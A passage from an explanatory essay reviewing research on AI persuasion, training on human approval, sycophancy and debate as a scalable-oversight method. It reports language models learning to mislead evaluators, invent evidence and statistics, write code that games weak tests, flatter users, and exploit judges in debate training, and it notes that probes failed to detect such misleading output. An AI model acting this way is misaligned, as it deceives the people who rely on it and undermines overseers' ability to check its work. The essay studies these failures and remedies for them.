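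Giving models personal information about the people they were trying to persuade added less than half a point on average, although many people worry that models will persuade by tailoring arguments to each person. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Further training and the instructions given to the model had larger effects, with further training raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The researchers tried several strategies from the study of persuasion, such as telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

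The models seemed to persuade mainly by making many checkable claims. Persuasion was about 0.3 points higher for each additional claim. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so listeners had little time to check the claims.

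The claims became less accurate as their number grew. Overall, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims rated accurate from 78% to 62%. The table shows, in percentage points, how some other changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
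| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply that a reward model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on examples of successful persuasion | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to make up facts instead of using real ones | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The second and third rows are for open models from the Llama family, and the last row is for the largest of them. A language model with web access did the fact-checking, and on a sample, its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

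These figures could mean that false claims persuade better than true ones, or that a model pressed to produce more claims makes more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Telling the model to make up facts didn't make it more persuasive, and conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The first test is fairly weak, because the instruction increased the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even so, the models could apparently persuade people without making false claims.

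The distinction matters less to the listener, who hears the false claims either way. With the most persuasive combination of settings the researchers identified, a model would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, it made between five and six, 16% of them inaccurate. The listener would therefore hear six or seven false claims instead of about one. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an arguer who picks whatever persuades best will make more claims and will have no reason to check them if the audience doesn't.

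Human experts can't produce facts as fast as AI systems can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

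Coached experts could match the AI when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. This comparison is fairer than some others. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the human advocate appeared in a 30-to-60-second video, while the chatbots could answer each participant for up to 500 seconds, so a difference in persuasiveness could come simply from the chatbots' extra time and ability to reply.

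An AI system that wins arguments by producing more information can do so on either side of a question. Whether the information favors the true side depends on how quickly someone can check it. In a group working on a logic puzzle, the listeners check each step as they hear it. Someone who hears 25 claims about immigration or housing in nine minutes can't do that, but an opponent who knows the subject might be able to check some of them for her.

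## Training language models on approval and on persuasion

In the experiments so far, people and language models argued for a side because somebody told or paid them to. Training changes the arguer itself. Researchers can test whether training a language model on people's approval also makes it more likely to be right.

### Rising approval without rising correctness

Wen and colleagues ran this test on two tasks. In the reading task, a model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had to choose between two answers to a question about it, then argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a program that solved a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, an average of 34 tests.

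For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers as evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an answer came from a model before or after its training.

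Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments in the same kind of task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply. For the programming task, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and passing the two easiest tests predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than real correctness did.

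| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

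Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right, rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the third. Wen and colleagues calculated it from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

With the first reward, evaluators judged wrongly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

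The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained version supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The earlier version also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. The trained version stuck to one answer and made subtler errors about cause and effect, so its reasoning seemed better even though it was not right more often.

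An evaluator wrote three to five tests, and the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of them, whereas the earlier model's usually failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but all of the evaluators' tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find. Training had also made the faulty programs more tangled, and evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests that missed the faults.

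When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The reward therefore seems to have mattered more than the training procedure.

They also tried to detect the misleading answers with a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Such probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a certain signal. On the models trained for approval, the probe did little better than guessing. An observer who tests a detector only on deliberate deceivers may therefore overestimate how well it works on reception-optimisers.

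### What the model and its judge could see

Wen and colleagues presented these results as a consequence of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the reading task, their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They looked through the code for an explanation and found two problems.

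The first problem was that the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, so the model received less than a tenth of a typical passage. Chandna and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o's answer was no for about 86% to 88% of the examples. The second problem was that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage.

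These problems explain much of the original result. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would have been right only about 56% of the time during training, so the model could learn little about being correct. It could still learn a lot about persuasion, because the reward model had no way to tell a real quotation from an invented one, which put it in the same position as the crowd that Gorgias's orator won over.

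Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, training with a general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

The re-examination covered only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model, and used no human evaluators. The repaired model still gave wrong answers 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how often people would accept them.

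Chandna and colleagues also changed several things at once. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the newer model or the new instructions were enough to stop its accuracy from falling.

There is less reason to doubt the programming result, but the training code did cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat this training without these limits.

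Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either and real evaluators don't have time to check a long article against every answer. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper never mentioned this choice, and that the judges in the earlier research had other ways to check an argument.

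The reply has some force. The human evaluators did have the passage, but 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, and they had three minutes. The re-examination doesn't change the finding that these evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the training. It does undermine the claim that ordinary training produces a model that misleads people in this way, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try not to hide the evidence from both the model and its judge. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how often models act on it.

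In the repaired experiment, where the model and its judge could both see the evidence, training on approval taught the model to be right more often. This result may not carry over to hurried human judges, because the judge must also be able to use the evidence, and a person with three minutes can't take in a whole passage at once as a reward model can.

### Agreeing with the user

Showing a judge the evidence may not be enough if she prefers to hear that she was right. Sharma and colleagues studied five leading AI assistants in 2023 and, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), found that all five were sycophantic across a range of writing tasks and that human raters tended to favour replies that matched the user's views. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) adds that optimising against models of those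 preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

The effect of biased ratings on a model depends on how the model behaved before training. If a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and training gives each endorsing answer twice the weight of a correcting one, the weights become 40 to 80, and the trained model endorses the belief a third of the time. If it had endorsed the belief in only 1% of its answers, the same training would raise that to about 2%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that already answers confidently regardless of what the user believes has little agreement to amplify.

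In computational experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration tested. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from becoming more common than it was before training.

A more recent study, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on whether sycophancy begins with preference training. It tested 13 versions of models from five families. Some were *base models*, trained only to continue text. Developers had further trained the others on example answers or on preferences. The models answered multiple-choice questions while scripted messages suggested other answers, so there was no human or simulated audience.

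Yao and colleagues first separated how much weight a model gives a user's opinion from how confident the model was beforehand. Earlier studies had mixed the two together. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong answer, B, a probability of 10%, so the right answer is eight times as likely as B. The user says, "I think the answer is B", and this makes B four times as likely relative to the right answer. The right answer is still twice as likely as B, so the model doesn't switch. A model that started with probabilities of 50% and 25% would switch to B after giving the remark the same weight.

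This matters because later training made the models much surer of their answers, usually without making them much more accurate. As a result, they changed their answers less often when the question included the user's suggestion, but they were no more sceptical of the suggestion. They were also harder to talk out of their mistakes. A developer who measured only how often a model changes its answer would wrongly conclude that training had made it more sceptical.

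Even the base models moved towards a suggested answer, and they moved further for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong. But much of this wasn't deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer was B.

When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answer. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had been least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been surest of. Naming an alternative changed even more answers. When the user included "I think the answer is B" with the question, it changed the later models' answers on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew, compared with 61% to 100% when the user said it as a reply.

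A user's disagreement can be evidence, so changing an answer isn't always a fault. But a model responding to evidence would give up a doubtful answer more readily than a firm one. In the OLMo-2 family, the trained versions gave up all their firmest answers when the user named an alternative. The released Qwen2.5 model gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so training doesn't have to produce this behaviour.

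Models in the Tülu-3 family gave way most often after training on example answers, and the preference training that followed made them do so less. In OLMo-2, giving way became more common at every stage. Sharma and colleagues may still be right that people reward agreement, but preference training can't be the only cause. The main experiments used fairly small models that gave single-letter answers without reasoning first, and larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

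### Training on a juror's belief

A developer can also reward a model directly for changing what a listener believes, instead of for winning approval. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, did this with records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A language model played the prosecutor, and a larger one played the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for a conviction. After each turn, the juror replied and stated the probability that it would convict.

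Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. The reward was the juror's final probability minus its initial one, plus a small bonus for using the required format. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%.

Training made the models more persuasive. Before training, the smaller model raised the stubborn juror's probability of convicting by 49 percentage points and the larger one by 37. Afterwards, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. But with this juror, the models also went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six. They misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, for example by urging it to update its belief.

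Fabrication was more common with jurors who were harder to convince. After training, the smaller model invented something in 73% of its games with the neutral juror and in nearly all of its games with the stubborn one. Both models also made more false claims when persuading someone to view a house and when giving nutrition advice, though they hadn't trained for either situation.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to compare how well 42 persuasive strategies worked, controlling for the strength of each case, the model and the instructions used. The strategies most closely associated with success included inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and pressing the juror to change its belief, but also honest ones such as logical argument. The reward neither favoured dishonesty as such nor gave credit for honesty, so the models could learn whatever worked and was easiest to find.

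The same language model played the juror and checked the arguments for fabrications. It could identify invented claims when asked to look for them, but arguments containing them still persuaded it when it played the juror. The students who read the flawed case for a comprehensive exam also missed faults that readers could notice. Human jurors might have believed fewer of the inventions, particularly with a defence lawyer present.

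### Whether the persuader still knows the truth

In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates argued that a skilled deceiver has to know the truth. Wei and colleagues tested whether their models kept track of it. They collected claims that the models had invented and asked versions of each model from different points in training whether the claims were true. In one case, a man stood trial for a killing in 1804, during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The prosecutor made a claim that the evidence didn't support, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

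Later versions of the models were worse than earlier ones at recognising invented claims, even when both judged the same claims. Claims the models invented late in training were easier to recognise, so the models didn't become more persuasive by telling subtler lies. They also made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the trial, although they were instructed to answer it truthfully.

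Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrications were mistakes rather than deliberate deception. This is plausible, since the models also misjudged claims outside the trial, where they had no case to win. But training had rewarded them for affirming whatever helped the prosecution, and they may have carried that habit into their answers. Either way, they became more persuasive and less reliable about what was true. Frankfurt predicted something similar for people who bullshit habitually.

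### Customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. An audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two competing messages at a time and explained their choices. El and Zou then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the winning messages. In a variant called *text feedback*, the models also learned to predict the audience's explanations.

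The study's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the gain comes from Llama and the rises come from Qwen. For social media, it pairs 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. This is the only comparison whose figures all come from one model trained in one way.

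The next table shows each model's gain and its false claims. All results use text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's share of the audience's choices exceeded 50% when it competed against its untrained version.

| Task and model | Gain with the audience (points) | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
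| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows and less common in the last, even though the models were told to be truthful. They were still rare. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. GPT-4o checked the claims, and human checkers agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts.

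El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description to the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the result with the simulated audience. But if training made only about three more pitches in a thousand misleading, most of the six-point gain must have come from something other than deception, perhaps a livelier style. The false claims may have come with that style, as they came with a larger number of claims in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

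The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misleading pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Neither simulated audience could check what the watch case was made of by buying it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish fabrications because they have outside knowledge.

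To measure the effect of training, Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 people read texts about ten political issues and rate their agreement before and after. The model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused some requests to make a text more persuasive, so the researchers first trained it on web pages that promoted conspiracy theories. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, where one argument had changed readers' ratings much more than the other.

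Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change in people's attitudes by 73%, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Training on the pairs added nothing detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues had found nearly the reverse with other Llama models. Dalmiere and colleagues took the pairs from the same collection as the persuasive arguments, so there may have been little left to learn from them. They hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they didn't measure whether the texts were true, so the experiment doesn't show how the training affected accuracy.

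### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues also tried to train the Old Bailey prosecutors without making them dishonest. They first gave the models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies, which alone reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger. Training the models on honest games played by GPT-5.4-mini brought the total reductions to 45% and 16%. But most of the improvement disappeared once the models were trained on the juror's belief again. They sometimes listed the unacceptable strategies correctly in their written reasoning and then used them anyway.

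Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of unacceptable strategy the checking model found. The most a prosecutor could gain from the stubborn juror was 0.9. Unacceptable strategies fell by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger. Combining the penalty with GPT-5.4-mini's honest games reduced them by 72% and 61%.

With the penalty alone, training increased the models' effect on the juror by only 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% for training without the penalty, which used a simpler set of instructions. Starting from the honest games made up some of the difference, especially for the larger model, perhaps because the games had given it examples of honest persuasion.

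Teaching the models to recognise fabrications had almost no effect on their honesty. They became nearly perfect at telling invented claims from real evidence but used about as many unacceptable strategies as before. Like Aristotle's sophist, they could recognise a false argument and still use it. The models trained with penalties became more honest without becoming much better at recognising fabrications.

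The penalties reduced threats and other forms of pressure more than they reduced distortion. One possible reason is that the penalty counted each kind of strategy only once per game, so a prosecutor that had invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without further penalty. Penalising every false claim might work better, but a checker would still have to identify the false claims. This was fairly easy in the Old Bailey cases because each came with a fixed list of evidence. The baker's second shop has no such list, so anyone who wanted to penalise Ames for his inventions would first have to investigate the shop.

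## Opposed arguers before a judge

One way to get the shop investigated is to pay a second adviser to find fault with what Ames says. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model take opposite sides of a question and make short statements in turn. A person then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and one copy's gain is the other's loss. Both copies are reception-optimisers, because training rewards them only for winning the judge's decision.

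The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. If so, a debater defending a false answer will usually lose to a competent opponent, and a model trained only to win will learn to choose true answers.

The judge needn't be able to answer the question alone. Irving told Quanta Magazine that he had been looking for ways to break hard questions into smaller ones, and that debate became a variant of this. OpenAI, where the three then worked, gave the example of someone choosing a holiday:

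1. Alice, one of the two models, researches the options and recommends Alaska. The traveller can't tell whether this is the best choice without repeating her research.
2. Bob, the other model, recommends Bali, which sounds appealing because it is warmer.
3. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. He hadn't thought of that.
4. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks.

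The traveller can check how long a passport takes, so the debate has moved from a question he couldn't answer to one he can. But by checking he learns only whether he can go to Bali, not whether he would enjoy it more than Alaska. He has to take the rest of Bob's case on trust, on the grounds that Alice would have attacked a weaker point if she had found one.

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so Irving and his co-authors tried the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels of a digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the program was correct 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose unhelpful pixels but couldn't fake any, which made lying harder than it is in most arguments.

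### A flaw that neither side can find

The main theoretical objection is that a liar can use an *obfuscated argument*, a false case whose flaw neither side can easily find. Suppose Ames gives the baker an argument with 100 technical steps, one of which is false, and Ames himself doesn't know which. His opponent is sure the conclusion is wrong, because he has seen similar shops fail, but he can't find the false step either. If he challenges a step at random, 99 times out of 100 the baker will examine a sound one and side with Ames, so the lie is easier to sustain than to refute. The baker could refuse to accept long arguments, but some true conclusions need them.

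Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One side, the *prover*, breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and they repeat the procedure on that smaller claim until they reach something the judge can check.

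In the example, Ames's opponent would say that each step is 99% likely to be true. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37%. To object, Ames would have to show that a particular estimate is too low, but he knows no more about where the flaw is than his opponent does.

The same estimates would also defeat an honest prover whose 100 steps are all true but hard to demonstrate. The guarantee therefore assumes that the honest side has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates of its parts. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as his opponent uses. Burke's case against the shop would be stable if he had several independent reasons, any of which was enough, but not if it depended on every link in a long chain. It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments.

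In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the protocol with language models, using questions with checkable answers about long texts. They describe the result as incentive misalignment, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

To test whether debate helps, experimenters need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. Many have used questions about short stories. Julian Michael describes the design in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show certified quotations to the judge, who hasn't read it. Experimenters compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single arguer defends an assigned answer that is right half the time. Michael treats consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, where people also rate an answer without hearing from an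 opponent.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong.

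*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. There were three rounds, and the whole transcript could have at most 900 words under either procedure, so judges couldn't do better with debate just because they had more to read. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
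|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguers were. In one method, a model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model that hadn't read the story picked the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. A perfectly persuasive consultant would always win, even in the half of cases where it argued for the wrong answer. Debaters did better when they had the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. Picking arguments purely for how convincing they were therefore led judges towards the truth only when both sides did it.

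This is good evidence for the bet in the original proposal, at least when quotations are available. A program marked quotations that matched the story as verified, and the judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations. A debater with the right answer could usually find a helpful passage, which the opponent then had to explain away. Milgrom and Roberts's informed rivals are in a similar position, since they can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

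### When the judge can see everything

In the story experiments, debate might have helped mainly by showing judges parts of a text they hadn't read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and others, 2024) tested this by adding problems in mathematics, coding and logic where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank. Debate also had little or no advantage over asking the judge to answer directly, and could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

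In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what determines whether debate works. A strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debates, a critic also said whether it agreed, and neither side had to defend an answer it had rejected. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

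The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

| Problems | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
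| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the third row was 7.3 points, so wording mattered too.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points because the critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that made the program fail. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge checked the solution much less often once the critic had spoken, treating the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. The baker would make the same mistake if she heard two advisers disagree about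 the lease and considered which one seemed more trustworthy instead of reading it.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges, so nearly all the benefit came from a single independent criticism. This fits poorly with the original proposal, in which a long exchange narrows the dispute to something simple. But these judges could already see the whole problem and solution, so they may have had less need for narrowing. The explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models.

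### People who start with strong beliefs

Judges outside the laboratory often have opinions before anyone argues. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The arguers were copies of GPT-4o with scientific references to cite, and the judges could question them. The researchers ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

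| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The study's abstract reports a 15.2% improvement from debate for people with mainstream views, but that figure is the difference between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. About half of the difference arose because consultancy made them less accurate. For the sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy wasn't statistically significant.

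Consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, but this didn't protect judges well. When a consultant disagreed with the judge, judges who were wrong ended up with the right answer 75% of the time, and judges who were right gave up the right answer 51% of the time. Debate helped mostly by preventing changes from right to wrong. Among judges with mainstream views, such changes happened in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. Debate wasn't significantly better than consultancy at correcting judges who had started out wrong.

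Rahman and colleagues also had language models judge the COVID-19 claims and claims about the climate. After a debate, models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged the COVID-19 claims correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for models without such a role.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. In the debate condition, each participant chose between two specific statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

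The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. The debate group's accuracy started below 50%, and people guessing between two answers tend to move back towards 50% if they guess again. But two other groups, which started near 50%, read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, although neither rise was significant. Pooling the three groups gives a rise from roughly 48% to 59%, so these debates seem to have helped people, but many still chose the wrong statement.

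The same debates had mixed effects on language models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge new information, and most of these models could already answer most of the questions. That explains their small gains but not Gemma's large loss. Another suggestion is that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat, but not overwhelmingly, stronger than the judge. Gemma may have been too weak to assess the arguments, but human judges presumably knew far less than the debaters and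 still benefited.

Adding judges helped people more than it helped models. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate didn't improve accuracy further. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. The reverse was true in panels of different models, so a panel may need members who don't share weaknesses.

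### Training models to win

The debaters in these experiments hadn't been trained to debate, although the 2018 proposal was about training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested such training with questions about stories. Earlier attempts to train debaters hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy, but this one did. The debaters still had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose true ones.

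*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) let the model choose its own answers to hard mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution, then argued against it as a critic in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

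Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, while a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The two-point difference is small and based on four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy lasting longer, which seems right, because on questions without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training then.

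Two other attempts to help the judge, asking it to compare two solutions and asking the solver to write in short numbered steps, made the exploitation worse. Weakening the judge made it easier to exploit even with a critic, but letting the solver answer the critic made up for much of the loss. Rebuttals therefore seem to matter more in training than in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, at least when the judge is weak.

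The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Their word limit prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

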